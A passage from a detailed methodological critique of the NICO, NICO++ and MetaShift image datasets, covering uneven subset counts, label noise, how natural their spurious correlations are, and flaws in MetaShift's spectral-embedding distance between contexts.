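| rock | 233 | 240 | 50 |
| autumn | 50 | 311 | 50 |
| winter | 364 | 831 | 50 |
| indoor | 50 | 437 | 313 |
| outdoor | 174 | 456 | 67 |
| dim | 276 | 322 | 50 |
| dark | 50 | 239 | 50 |
| **Total** | **2,206** | **4,620** | **792** |

Zhang and colleagues list 50 pictures of penguins in autumn and 396 of penguins in water. No shared subset has fewer than 50 pictures, and about one in eight has exactly 50. The collectors probably had a minimum of 50 and, for rare combinations, stopped soon after reaching it. The class-specific subsets are smaller, averaging about 68 pictures compared with 205 for the shared ones, and a great many have exactly 30.

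The counts are therefore a poor guide to how often people photograph a scene. NICO++ has 89 images of dogs on stairs and 30 of dogs with their tongues out, though the latter must be at least as common in photographs.

Accuracy on a subset of 50 pictures has a margin of error of up to about 14 points either way. *Rank2Replace* (Feng, Liao and Lin, 2026), a study of a new training method, avoids this problem by using the two held-out contexts as test groups instead of every pairing of class and context. Its "worst-group accuracy" on NICO++ is the accuracy in the worse of the two contexts, averaged over the pictures of all classes. On MetaShift, it is the accuracy on the worst of four pairings, such as outdoor cats. The NICO++ measure is much less strict, because averaging over classes can hide very low accuracy on one class in one context.

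The uneven numbers also create unplanned spurious correlations. About 40% of the monitors are indoors, compared with 9% of the dogs. Even if a developer gives every class equal weight in training, an indoor picture is about four times as likely to show a monitor as a dog. A classifier trained on NICO++ can therefore learn shortcuts even before a researcher applies any of NICO's four settings. For a clean comparison, a researcher has to draw the same number of pictures from each subset, and that number can't exceed the size of the smallest subset.

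### Tests that use both kinds of context

The shared contexts let researchers run the standard tests that were not possible with NICO. The class-specific contexts are for what Zhang and colleagues call flexible domain generalisation, in which each class has its own training and test contexts.

In one version, they randomly choose two shared contexts to dominate the training pictures of a class. Twelve of its other contexts are minor ones in training, and the last six are for testing. They use every picture from the two dominant contexts and 50 from each of the others. If the dominant contexts for dogs were water and winter, the training set would contain 1,717 dogs from those two and at most 600 from the twelve minor ones. A dominant context would have, on average, about 17 times as many pictures as a minor one, a far stronger imbalance than He and colleagues used.

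Because the choice is random for each class, water might dominate the training pictures of dogs and be a test context for cats. A classifier that has learned to associate water with dogs would then mistake some cats in water for dogs. The test therefore mixes NICO's proportional, compositional and adversarial settings, though how adversarial it is depends on chance. In a second version, Zhang and colleagues choose the dominant contexts from four that are never test contexts for any class, which removes the misleading link between dominant contexts and classes in the test.

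The figure of 50 pictures conflicts with the published counts, because many class-specific subsets have only 30. Either those subsets contributed fewer pictures or the counts are incomplete. Incomplete counts might also explain some of the 14,000 missing images.

A 2022 competition used NICO++ in both ways. According to *NICO Challenge*, one track tested generalisation across the shared contexts, and a second tested "hybrid" contexts. Entrants could not start from pretrained models, because these might already have learned from pictures of the test contexts.

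### How much of NICO++ is public

Six of the ten shared contexts (autumn, rock, dim, grass, outdoor and water) were public when Zhang and colleagues published their paper at a 2023 conference. Each of their three standard tests holds out two of these contexts and trains on the other four. The paper's appendices report further tests that other researchers could not repeat, because they involve the four contexts that were not yet public (sand, winter, indoor and dark).

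The public part does not seem to have grown. *Generating Risky Samples with Conformity Constraints via Diffusion Models* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses the same six contexts, although several of the team helped make NICO++. It generates 120 artificial pictures for each class and 7,200 in all, which implies 60 classes. In November 2026 Feng and colleagues also used 60 classes in six contexts, with 88,866 pictures in total.

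Most results on NICO++ therefore concern about 38% of the collection. The public version leaves out "indoor" and "winter", and none of its remaining contexts is clearly indoor or snowy, so nobody outside the team can use it to train a classifier on outdoor images and test it on indoor ones.

Feng and colleagues also searched for duplicate files and kept one copy of each picture, but if the copies had conflicting class or context labels, they deleted them all. This removed 2,148 files, or 2.4%. The share is small, but a duplicate with two context labels can end up in both the training and the test set, as often happens in MetaShift. Feng and colleagues did not look for cropped or recompressed copies, which are common on the web, so some overlap probably remains.

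### Choosing contexts or taking every tag

For NICO++, Zhang and colleagues found images for all 800 pairs of a class with a shared context, whereas MetaShift lacks most of its possible pairs. Zhang and colleagues could keep searching for images, while Liang and Zou had a fixed set of photographs. NICO++ is therefore a much better source for a test in which every class must appear in every context.

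The drawback of choosing contexts by hand is that the list is short and depends on the judgment of a few people. MetaShift has 1,853 contexts, and no one had to think of dog(surfboard) in advance. NICO++ has ten shared contexts, and a classifier could depend on something that is not among them, such as the presence of a person's hand. The class-specific contexts help with this only if someone thought to include the relevant one.

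MetaShift also makes overlapping contexts easier to handle. Its photographs have many tags each, so a researcher can find and remove every training picture of a dog that also contains grass. In NICO and NICO++, each picture has one context label. The annotators presumably saw the grass in the dog(eating) pictures, but the labels do not record it, so removing those pictures would take another round of annotation or a model that can recognise grass.

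MetaShift's contexts can be trivial or missing because they depend on what workers mentioned. In NICO and NICO++, people confirmed that each picture fits its context, but the pictures came from high-ranking search engine results for a phrase, so they may be unusually clear or striking examples of it.

Experiments often use less data from MetaShift than from NICO++, although MetaShift is the larger collection. Feng and colleagues, for example, test their method on two of MetaShift's 410 classes, cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors, with 1,700 pictures for training and validation and 576 for testing. They also test it on all 60 classes in the public part of NICO++, in all six contexts. MetaShift offers thousands of possible tests, but each one takes work to prepare, so it is easier to use the few that Liang and Zou had already prepared.

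## How natural are the correlations in these datasets?

Liang and Zou write that indoor and outdoor settings have a "natural spurious correlation" with cats and dogs. "Natural" could mean that the photographs are real, that people photograph cats indoors more often than dogs, or that this tendency is as strong in the training set as in ordinary photo collections. The difference matters because a developer whose classifier does 20 points worse on outdoor cats can expect a similar loss in use only if the training pictures had a realistic mixture of settings.

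### Real photographs and real habits

Almost all the pictures are real photographs. The exceptions are in the class-specific contexts of NICO++, where Zhang and colleagues list 30 helicopter images under the context "clipart". Search engines also return retouched advertising pictures, and annotators who checked only the class and the context had no reason to reject them.

It seems obvious that people photograph cats indoors more than dogs, but the datasets provide only thin evidence for it. Visual Genome would be the best place to look, because nobody collected its cats and dogs by setting. However, Liang and Zou do not say how many of them are indoors and outdoors. The published counts for NICO and NICO++ allow a rough check:

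| Collection | Contexts compared | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO | at home : in street | 274 : 177 (61% at home) | 92 : 87 (51% at home) |
| NICO++ | indoor : outdoor | 518 : 249 (68% indoor) | 437 : 456 (49% indoor) |

In both collections the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs are about evenly split. We would expect a difference in this direction, but the percentages mean little because He and colleagues tried to collect similar numbers of images for every context, which would hide part of any real difference. The result also depends on which contexts count as outdoors. If NICO's grass, snow, beaches, rivers and trees count along with its streets, only 30% of the cats and 11% of the dogs are at home. Cats are still at home more often, but the low percentages mainly reflect how many outdoor contexts He and colleagues listed.

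### Who sets the strength of a correlation

Visual Genome includes pictures of dogs with beds, and Liang and Zou used them for training in one version of their cat-and-dog test. They left these pictures out of the version that later papers have adopted, so a bed in a training picture always appears with a cat. *HSFM* (2026), which proposes a training method for spurious correlations, reports that this training set contains 231 cats with sofas, 380 cats with beds, 145 dogs with benches and 367 dogs with bikes. The perfect correlation between class and context comes from the design of the test, though the uneven numbers within each class probably reflect the photographs available.

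Liang and Zou's indoor and outdoor test is less extreme. They set the share of exceptions, meaning outdoor cats and indoor dogs, at 12%, 6% or 1% of the training pictures. The 1% figure is far from the share in Visual Genome. The 12% version uses about 204 exceptions for training and another 288 for testing, half of the 576 test pictures, so Visual Genome must contain at least 492. If those were 1% of its cats and dogs with a known setting, it would have about 49,000 photographs of these animals, over two-fifths of the whole collection, which is not believable. A share of 12% would imply about 4,100 photographs, which is plausible. The true share could also be higher, because 492 is a minimum.

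The scripts for MetaShift have a setting for the number of exceptions, so users can make the correlation as strong as they like. The scripts also produce an "unmixed" version, which contains all the photographs in each of the four groups. Before any changes, this version has a stronger correlation than the 1% test, because its training folder has only indoor cats and outdoor dogs and its test folder has only the exceptions. But a researcher can pool the folders and split the pictures at random, which preserves the proportions in Visual Genome.

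*Change is Hard* (2023), a comparison of training methods on 12 datasets, uses the unmixed version. It describes the correlation as a tendency, with cats more likely to be indoors and dogs outdoors. This kind of test is probably the closest MetaShift gets to a correlation of natural strength.

*$A^2$* (2026), a study of how well image models locate objects, goes to the opposite extreme with eight kinds of animal from MetaShift. For each kind, half of the contexts occur only in training and the other half only in the test, which gives 73 training subsets and 77 test subsets. Since the contexts are divided separately for each animal, a fence could be a training context for zebras and a test context for horses. A classifier that had learned to associate fences with zebras would then do badly on horses near fences. The test is demanding, but such complete separation is unnatural, since photographers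 don't avoid fences when they photograph horses.

He and colleagues give a reason for the proportions in NICO's tests. They let one context dominate each class because, they say, a few visual contexts are common in nature and most are rare, roughly following a power law. A simple power law makes the second most common context half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With ten contexts, the most common one then has this share of the pictures:

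1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) = 34%

This is close to 36%, the dominant context's share at the highest training ratio He and colleagues used, 5:1. The strength of the imbalance is therefore reasonable. Its other features are less natural, because they gave the nine minor contexts equal shares and picked the dominant one at random for each class, so holes could be the most common context for rats and cages for dogs.

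Setting the proportions is sensible in an experiment because it lets researchers see how accuracy changes as exceptions become rarer. The correlation also has no single natural strength to copy, since an animal shelter has many pictures of dogs indoors and a hiking club has few. But each accuracy figure applies to one mixture, so a developer whose pictures have a different mixture should expect a different loss of accuracy.

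### Whose photographs these are

Even the proportions in Visual Genome differ from those of everyday photography. Its images are those that appear in both COCO and YFCC100M, according to *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020). A scene is therefore in MetaShift only if someone chose to photograph it and put the photograph on Flickr, and COCO's makers then selected that photograph.

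COCO's makers influenced which objects appear together. They often searched Flickr for pairs of objects, such as a dog and a car, because searches for a single object tended to return posed pictures with the object in the centre. Searching for pairs gave them more varied scenes, but it also made some combinations common in COCO.

Liang and Zou acknowledge that MetaShift may inherit biases from Visual Genome, such as an under-representation of women with snowboards. A classifier trained on such pictures could learn to classify people with snowboards as men, and a test set from the same source would contain few women with snowboards to reveal the mistake.

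NICO and NICO++ depend on search engines, which find a scene only if the page around the picture describes it. This probably explains why NICO++ has 699 pictures of cats in winter, more than in any other shared context, but only 518 of cats indoors. People surely photograph more cats indoors than in snow, but when they post the pictures, they are likely to mention the snow and hardly ever write "indoors".

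The effect is hard to separate from the collectors' own choices, because they decided how many phrases to search for and when to stop. Measuring it would require taking a random sample of people's photographs, labeling the contexts, and comparing their frequencies with those in the datasets. The same sample could show how much COCO's selection changed the frequencies in Visual Genome. Both kinds of selection occurred, but without such a comparison we don't know how much they affect a classifier's accuracy.

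### What the annotators left out

A missing tag in MetaShift does not prove that an object is absent. Krishna and colleagues report that the number of relations per photograph ranged from one to more than 60. Some scenes are simpler than others, but this range suggests that some photographs were also described much less thoroughly.

There is indirect evidence that the gaps in Visual Genome's labels are large enough to affect training. Object detectors normally learn to treat every unlabeled part of a picture as background. *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem* (2020) tests an alternative that treats unlabeled parts as unknown, since they may contain objects that the annotators missed. On Visual Genome, with 1,600 of the most common kinds of object, detectors trained this way did clearly better at every setting. Results on two other collections suggested that the method's advantage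 grows as more labels are missing. These results fit the paper's observation that Visual Genome is missing many labels, but the paper does not give a percentage.

The nearest comparison for the percentage of objects that are labeled is Open Images, another large collection of labeled photographs. For *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), two experts searched 100 random images for unlabeled objects of 600 kinds. The existing labels covered 43% of all the objects present, or 59% excluding objects that were very small, mostly hidden or cut off by the edge of the image.

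These figures don't transfer directly to Visual Genome. In Open Images, a classifier proposed the labels and people confirmed them, so an object the classifier missed was unlikely to get a label. Visual Genome's workers looked at the pictures and wrote up to 50 phrases about each one, which may have covered more objects. But Hudson and Manning later dropped rare and vague terms, which must have removed some correct tags.

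It is still possible to work out what gaps of this size would do. Suppose that a share p of the photographs really contain an object, and that a share r of those have the tag. Among the photographs without the tag, the share that contain the object anyway is

p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

In one test, Liang and Zou train a classifier on dogs with cabinets or beds and test it on dogs with shelves. They remove photographs that occur in both training and test, but they can find them only by their tags. If 30% of the photographs of dogs with cabinets also showed a shelf, and 59% of the shelves had tags, then 15% of the photographs without a "shelf" tag would still show one. If only 43% of the shelves had tags, the figure would be 20%. The classifier could therefore have seen many dogs with shelves in training, although shelves should be new to it.

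The problem would be smaller for a distant context such as surfboards. Very few photographs of dogs with surfboards also show a shelf, so hardly any untagged shelves could remain. Missing tags therefore weaken mild shifts but have almost no effect on severe ones.

Some tags are also wrong. Liang and Zou mention that annotators may have labeled people as male by default when the picture did not show their gender. "Male" and "female" are among MetaShift's attributes, so these labels could put photographs in the wrong subsets.

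### Does noise make the test more realistic?

Liang and Zou reply that nobody is likely to collect a set of dog pictures that are all indoors, but that a set with 80% indoor and 20% outdoor pictures is quite possible. Incomplete tags would produce this kind of mixture, so they think the noise makes the task "more realistic and challenging".

The realism argument is reasonable for training sets. Real collections have exceptions, so a few outdoor dogs among the indoor ones make the pictures more like what a developer would have. But such exceptions should make the task easier. In Liang and Zou's experiment, ordinary training did much better on the worst group when there were more exceptions. The noise would mainly hurt training methods that use the context labels, because some of those labels would be wrong.

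Noise also makes the strength of the correlation uncertain. If p is the intended share of exceptions and a share e of all photographs have the wrong context label, the real share is

p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e

If 5% of the labels are wrong, an intended exception rate of 1% becomes 5.9%, and an intended rate of 12% becomes 15.8%. The researcher believes that exceptions are twelve times as common in one training set as in the other, when they are less than three times as common. The 5% is only an example, but even a low error rate matters when exceptions are meant to be rare.

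The reply also does not cover errors in the test set. Suppose a classifier is right on 50% of outdoor cats and 90% of indoor cats. If a tenth of the photographs in the "outdoor cat" group are really of indoor cats, the measured accuracy for that group is 54%, and the classifier looks less dependent on context than it is. Unlike exceptions in the training data, these errors do not correspond to anything in the real use of a classifier, so they do not make the test more realistic.

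Noise of this kind doesn't invalidate a large difference in accuracy, and the real effect of a change of context is probably larger than the measured one. Small differences between training methods are harder to trust, especially when one method depends on the context labels more than another. *Change is Hard* acknowledges that classes and contexts in its 12 datasets may be mislabeled, and leaves the study of the effect to future work.

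### Yachts, polar bears and mushrooms

Later papers often describe the contexts in MetaShift as backgrounds. *HSFM* refers to "shelf backgrounds", although the rule for forming subsets only requires a shelf somewhere in the picture. For NICO the description would be less accurate still, because some of its contexts are attributes of the object. Sorting their 188 subsets by kind of context gives these numbers:

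| Kind of context | Animals | Vehicles | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | 65 | 73 | 138 (73%) | in forest, at station, in sunset |
| Action or pose | 28 | 2 | 30 (16%) | lying, taking off |
| Type, colour or material | 4 | 6 | 10 (5%) | white bear, yacht, double decker |
| Company of people | 3 | 7 | 10 (5%) | horse beside people |

A few contexts, such as a truck in a race, could go in another row, but most of NICO's contexts would still be surroundings. The ten contexts that are types, colours or materials contain about 1,940 images, or 8% of the collection, and are concentrated in a few classes. Sailboats, yachts and wooden boats make up 36% of the boat images.

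When the context is an animal's color, a classifier's failure can have more than one cause. A white bear is usually a polar bear, and people usually photograph polar bears on snow or ice. If a classifier trained on black and brown bears fails on white ones, it may have relied on forests and rivers in the background, or it may never have learned what a polar bear looks like. Only the first explanation involves a spurious correlation, because an animal's coat is part of the animal and a reasonable feature for a classifier to use.

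This problem is worse in the class-specific contexts of NICO++. Of the ten contexts for mushrooms, only "in basket" describes the surroundings, and it has 62 of the 887 images. The others are mostly species and colours, such as *Flammulina velutipes* and purple. For bears, six of the ten contexts are colours, species or things that are not bears, and they contain 57% of the bear images. The ten contexts that all classes share have much less of this problem, since each describes a place, a season or the light. A researcher studying the effect of surroundings should use only these shared contexts.

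### A split by colour

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) divided NICO's 12,980 animal pictures by colour (hue, saturation and brightness) rather than by context, because they judged that few of the contexts represent distinct environments. They were studying networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are typical parts learned in training. To find out whether the prototypes would show the animals or the background, they needed training and test pictures with different backgrounds.

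Of the 100 animal contexts in NICO, 65 name surroundings, but some of these overlap, such as "in river" and "in water" for cats. To separate backgrounds cleanly, a researcher would have to drop the other 35 contexts and merge some of the 65. Different animals would then be left with different contexts.

Splitting by colour avoids these problems and uses every picture. It probably puts many snowy scenes on one side and many green ones on the other. But an animal's own colour can affect which side its picture falls on. NICO doesn't provide outlines that would make the animals easy to exclude, so a polar bear filling the frame may count as a white scene. The split also has no named contexts, so if accuracy falls, nobody can tell whether snow, darkness or white fur was responsible.

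Each network classified about 90% of the test pictures correctly. They may have coped well with a hard shift, or the shift may have been easy. Distinguishing the two would require training the same networks on a random split of the same pictures. The pictures also lack outlines, so Schlinge and colleagues used only a collection of bird photographs, which has them, to measure how much the prototypes overlapped with the background.

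Schlinge and colleagues were looking for a usable test and did not check NICO's labels. Feng and colleagues checked NICO++ for duplicate files, not for wrong labels. Two people could check labels directly with fairly little work. If they examined 400 random photographs from the cat and dog subsets of MetaShift and noted whether each was taken indoors or outdoors, they could estimate the share of wrong labels to within about 5 percentage points. They could also count the photographs that have no indoor or outdoor label, to see how far the published tests depend on scenes whose setting was easy to infer.

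## How does MetaShift calculate the distance between two contexts?

Liang and Zou wanted to control the size of the shift in a test, so they needed a way to measure it. They use the meta-graph of a class, whose edges connect subsets that share photographs, to give each subset coordinates. The distance d between two subsets is the straight-line distance between their coordinates. For example, dog(shelf) is 0.44 from the dogs with cabinets or beds and 1.43 from the dogs with boats or surfboards.

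### How much two subsets overlap

The edge weight is the overlap coefficient:

overlap(X, Y) = photographs in both X and Y / photographs in the smaller of the two

For example, if cat(sink) has 100 photographs, cat(faucet) has 60, and 48 photographs belong to both, the overlap coefficient is 48/60 = 0.8. The Jaccard index, a more familiar measure, divides the 48 shared photographs by the number of distinct photographs across the two subsets, which gives 48/(100 + 60 − 48) = 0.43.

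The two measures differ most when one subset is much larger than the other. If dog(truck) had 40 photographs and all of them were also among the 400 in dog(vehicle), the overlap coefficient would be 1 and the Jaccard index 0.1. The overlap coefficient is always 1 when one subset lies entirely inside another, which makes it sensible for finding tags that are special cases of other tags. But a score of 1 does not mean that the subsets look alike, since nine tenths of the photographs in dog(vehicle) would have no truck tag in this example.

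Very common tags also get high scores by chance. If two tags were unrelated, their expected overlap coefficient would be the size of the larger subset divided by the number of photographs of the class. A tag such as "wall" that appeared on 40% of cat photographs would have an overlap coefficient of about 0.4 with any smaller, unrelated subset.

Liang and Zou remove edges whose weight is below a threshold, which they suggest setting at 0.1. This removes many accidental overlaps, though not those with very common tags. For the smallest subsets, a single photograph can determine whether an edge remains. If a subset has 25 photographs, sharing two with a larger subset gives a weight of 0.08 and no edge, while sharing three gives 0.12 and an edge.

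### From overlaps to coordinates

Spectral embedding gives each node of a network a position, so that nodes with heavy edges between them end up close together. Bonald (2020), in *Spectral Methods for Graph Embedding*, compares the edges to springs that pull the nodes together. A heavier edge is a stronger spring, and the method looks for the arrangement with the least energy:

minimise the sum, over all pairs of subsets, of edge weight × (distance between the two)²

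With no other conditions, the best arrangement would put every subset at the same point, where the sum is zero. Liang and Zou therefore use the two standard constraints. If X is a table with one row per subset and one column per coordinate, these are:

- Xᵀ1 = 0: the numbers in each column add up to zero, so the arrangement is centred on the origin.
- XᵀX = I: the squares in each column add up to 1, and the columns are perpendicular to each other.

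The second constraint keeps the subsets from all collapsing onto the origin and stops the method from using the same coordinate twice. The first rules out a column with the same number in every row, which could satisfy the second constraint while putting all the subsets at one point.

The solution comes from a matrix called the Laplacian, L = D − A. A contains the edge weights, and D has each subset's total edge weight on its diagonal. Consider four subsets of cat photographs in a chain, with invented weights of 0.8 for sink–faucet, 0.1 for faucet–fence and 0.8 for fence–bench. The middle edge is just heavy enough to survive the threshold. The Laplacian is:

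| | sink | faucet | fence | bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sink** | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| **faucet** | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 |
| **fence** | 0 | −0.1 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| **bench** | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0.8 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of four numbers that the matrix multiplies by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. Every row of the Laplacian adds up to zero, so a list of four equal numbers is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. Starnini's *Spectral Graph Embedding* shows the same for a network of six nodes. The method skips this eigenvector because it would put all the subsets in the same place. It uses the eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues instead, and each one provides one coordinate for every subset.

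In the chain, the first useful eigenvalue is about 0.094, and its eigenvector gives these positions on a line:

sink 0.53, faucet 0.47, fence −0.47, bench −0.53

The four numbers add up to zero and their squares add up to 1. For the sink, multiplying the matrix by these numbers gives 0.8 × 0.530 − 0.8 × 0.468, or about 0.05, which matches the eigenvalue, 0.094, times the sink's number, 0.530. The eigenvalue is the energy of the arrangement. The weak middle spring contributes 0.1 × 0.94² = 0.088, and the two strong springs contribute about 0.003 each.

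The distance is 0.06 from sink to faucet and 1.06 from sink to bench. As desired, the method separates the bathroom from the outdoors at the chain's weakest edge.

### Why not use the overlap itself?

Liang and Zou considered measuring similarity by edge weight, but preferred the coordinates because an edge weight does not account for the neighbouring subsets.

In the chain, cat(sink) shares no photographs with cat(fence) or cat(bench), so both are equally far from it by raw overlap. With coordinates, the fence is slightly closer, at a distance of 1.00, because it has some connection to the faucet. Coordinates should help more in a real meta-graph. Very few photographs of dogs with shelves can also show a bench, a bike, a boat or a surfboard, so raw overlaps would hardly differ between these contexts. Coordinates let Liang and Zou
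 place benches and bikes at 1.12 from shelves, and boats and surfboards at 1.43.

Coordinates are also easy to average. Liang and Zou combine two contexts in most of their training sets, and they place each merged subset at the average of its parts' coordinates, weighted by size. If a subset of 300 photographs is at 0.5 and one of 100 is at 0.1, the merged subset is at 0.4.

Averaging works well when the parts are close together. If they are far apart, the average can fall where there are no photographs. For example, merging equal numbers of cats with sinks and cats with benches would put the average at 0, halfway between the bathroom and the outdoors. A merged subset's distance from the test subset is never greater than the average distance of its photographs, and it is usually smaller. One of Liang and Zou's training sets combines trucks with traffic lights and trucks with dogs, which do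 not seem to have much in common, so its distance of 1.52 from truck(airplane) may understate how far away the separate parts are.

Subset size affects the edge weights, but only merging uses it to give larger subsets more influence. Bonald, Hollocou and Lelarge note in *Weighted Spectral Embedding of Graphs* (2018) that the choice of Laplacian implicitly determines how much each node counts. The version in Liang and Zou's paper gives every subset the same weight, whether it has 25 photographs or a thousand. Bonald and colleagues propose a version in which the user sets the weights, and the number of photographs would be an obvious choice for MetaShift.

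### The number of coordinates

The chain needed only one coordinate to separate indoors from outdoors, but real meta-graphs have many more subsets and may need several. Liang and Zou call the number of coordinates K and do not say what value they used. In a network as small as the chain, the choice changes the distances completely:

| Pair | Overlap | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
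| sink–faucet | 0.8 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| faucet–fence | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.41 |
| sink–fence | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| sink–bench | 0 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.41 |

With two coordinates, the sink is further from the faucet than the faucet is from the fence, although the fraction of photographs shared by the sink and faucet is eight times the fraction shared by the faucet and fence. The second coordinate separates the ends of the chain from the middle. It has far more energy than the first (its eigenvalue is 1.6), but the constraints give both coordinates the same total spread.

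With three coordinates, every distance is the same, so the distances contain no information about the photographs. This happens in any network with n subsets once K reaches n − 1. Adding a column that contains 1/√n in every row to the n − 1 coordinate columns gives a square table whose columns all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The rows of such a table also have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, so any two rows are √(1 + 1) = √2 apart. The added column doesn't affect this distance because it has the same value in every row.

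A sensible K is well below this limit. Liang and Zou probably used more than two coordinates, because they plotted the cat subsets with t-SNE, a method for showing points with many coordinates in two dimensions. In the plot, similar subsets are close together, and subsets that the Louvain algorithm put in the same community tend to form clusters. This suggests that their K was reasonable, but it only checks that the two calculations agree, since both start from the same edge weights.

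### Distances above the maximum

Under the printed constraints, no distance can exceed √2, or about 1.414. With one coordinate, the squares of all the positions add up to 1, so two subsets at positions a and b have a² + b² of at most 1. The square of their distance is then

(a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²) ≤ 2

With more coordinates, the result follows from the case of n − 1 coordinates, where every distance is exactly √2. Leaving out coordinates can only shorten a distance. Merging subsets cannot increase the largest distance either, because two averages cannot be further apart than the most distant pair of their members.

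Yet four of the sixteen distances that Liang and Zou report in their main experiments (1.42, 1.43, 1.44 and 1.52) are greater than √2. Rounding does not explain even the smallest of these, because √2 rounds to 1.41. They must have used a different calculation from the one they published, or made a mistake.

The other distances also look large. For K coordinates and n subsets, the printed constraints fix the typical distance (the root of the average squared distance over all pairs):

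typical distance = √(2K / (n − 1))

An average class in MetaShift has about 31 subsets, so without rescaling, the typical distance would be 0.37 with two coordinates and 0.82 with ten. Liang and Zou's sixteen distances average 0.94. This higher average also suggests that they rescaled the coordinates, but it is weak evidence by itself because they chose some of the pairs to be far apart.

One common rescaling moves each subset to a distance of 1 from the origin, so two subsets can be up to 2 apart. The spectral embedding program by de Lara and Bonald (2018), *Source code for sknetwork.embedding.spectral*, does this by default. Its default settings would put sink and fence exactly 2 apart in the chain. Liang and Zou's description doesn't show that they used this program, but if they did, they probably changed K, which is 2 by default.

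Another possibility is that the second constraint weights the squares by each subset's total edge weight, as lecture notes from the University of Minnesota do for Laplacian eigenmaps, the method that Liang and Zou cite. Sink and bench would then be 1.15 apart instead of 1.06, and distances could exceed √2 between subsets whose total edge weight is below 1. In a meta-graph with dozens of overlapping subsets, most totals are probably higher than that, which would make typical distances smaller. Moving every subset to length 1 therefore seems the likelier explanation. Bonald lists another variant, which divides each coordinate by a power of its eigenvalue. Dividing by the square root would put sink and bench about 3.5 apart.

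The published descriptions leave the normalisation and the value of K unclear. On the MetaShift website, Liang and Zou say only that the distances come from spectral embeddings. Hugging Face's *Add MetaShift dataset* contains the code of the loading program, which calculates no edge weights, coordinates or distances. Anyone who wants to reproduce the sixteen distances would have to find these settings in Liang and Zou's own scripts or ask them.

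These details can matter a great deal. Bonald tested several settings on a network of 10,012 Wikipedia articles by grouping the articles by their coordinates and comparing the groups with ten known subject categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the preferred settings scored 0.30. The score fell to 0.19 without scaling to length 1, and to 0.14 with the plain Laplacian instead of the version that accounts for total edge weight. MetaShift uses shared photographs rather than links between articles, so its best settings could be different. But a researcher who calculates new distances with a standard program cannot assume that they are on the same scale as the published ones, or that they put the contexts in the same order.

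### When the graph falls apart

Removing weak edges can split a meta-graph into separate pieces. If the edge between faucet and fence had a weight of 0.09, the threshold would remove it and break the chain in two. With one coordinate, sink and faucet would be at the same point, and both would be at a distance of 1 from fence and bench.

This looks harmless in the example, but the distance between two pieces no longer has anything to do with the photographs. If the first piece has m subsets and the second has the remaining n − m, the distance is

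√(1/m + 1/(n − m))

In a class with 31 subsets, a single isolated subset would be 1.02 from all the others, but two pieces of 15 and 16 subsets with no edges between them would be only 0.36 apart. If there are more pieces than the coordinates can separate, the distances also depend on which of several equally good solutions the program finds.

De Lara and Bonald's program handles disconnected networks by adding a small weight to every pair of nodes. Liang and Zou do not say whether any of their 410 meta-graphs were disconnected or how they handled any that were. Disconnection is probably rare for cats and dogs, which have many overlapping subsets, and more common for classes with few photographs.

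Missing tags make such breaks more likely. If workers tagged only a fraction r of the objects in the larger subset's context and missed the rest at random, the measured overlap would be about r times the real one. At r = 0.59, the rate that the Open Images team found for clearly visible objects, a real overlap of 0.15 would become 0.09, and the edge would disappear.

### Tags, not pictures

MetaShift calculates distances from the images' tags alone, without using their pixels. Two contexts that often occur together can therefore be close even if they look quite different, as a dark cabinet and a white bed do. Contexts that look similar may be far apart because few photographs contain both, which might be true of a snowy field and a white beach. The distances also don't reflect lighting, the size of the animal in the picture, or its breed, except where these correlate with certain tags.

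An advantage of ignoring the pixels is that the distance doesn't depend on how any particular network measures visual similarity, so it cannot favour the classifier under test.

Liang and Zou also calculate the distance, d, before deleting the photographs that the training and test sets share. Those shared photographs made the two subsets close, so a low d may understate the shift between the photographs that remain.

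Each class has its own meta-graph, so distances for different classes may not be comparable. In Liang and Zou's tests, dogs with cabinets or beds are 0.44 from dogs with shelves, and horses with dirt or trees are 0.44 from horses with barns, but the two shifts may not be equally large. By the formula for the typical distance, a class with 101 subsets has typical distances a little over half as large as a class with 31, given the same K. Scaling every subset to length 1 would remove much of this effect, but the positions would still depend on which other contexts the class has. It is safer to compare distances within a class, such as those from several training sets to the same test subset.

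The distance also depends only on the class whose context changes. In the cat-and-dog test, it is the distance between the training dogs and the test dogs, so the cats don't affect it. It would be the same if the training cats were on surfboards instead of sofas, although a classifier could then learn very different shortcuts. When Liang and Zou added eight more kinds of animal to the test, the task clearly became harder, but the four distances did not change.

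*Learning Optimal Features via Partial Invariance* (Choraria, Ferwana and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of distance on MetaShift to choose training contexts close to the test context. The paper's theory instead defines distance as the number of features whose relation to the label differs between two environments. Shared tags can approximate that distance only if contexts that occur in the same photographs also tend to have the same relations between features and labels. This is plausible for a sink and a faucet, but the meta-graph contains no information about those relations.

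## Does accuracy fall as MetaShift's distance grows?

Liang and Zou varied the distance d between training and test contexts in four tasks, and accuracy fell as d grew in all of them. But accuracy at the same distance differed greatly between tasks. Part of the fall probably comes from a spurious correlation that became stronger as d increased.

### Four tasks with fixed test pictures

Each task has two classes, but the test pictures all show one class in one context. Liang and Zou changed only the training contexts of the tested class and kept the training pictures of the other class the same. In the cat-and-dog task they used 400 training pictures each time, so a smaller training set cannot explain lower accuracy.

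These are the contexts in each task, with semicolons between the four training sets:

| Test subset | Training contexts of the other class | Training contexts of the tested class, nearest to farthest |
|---|---|---|
| dog(shelf), 129 images | cats: sofa, bed | cabinet, bed; bag, box; bench, bike; boat, surfboard |
| truck(airplane), 161 images | buses: clock, traffic light | cone, fence; bike, mirror; flag, tower; traffic light, dog |
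| horse(barn), 140 images | elephants: fence, rock | dirt, trees; fence, helmet; car, wagon; statue, cart |
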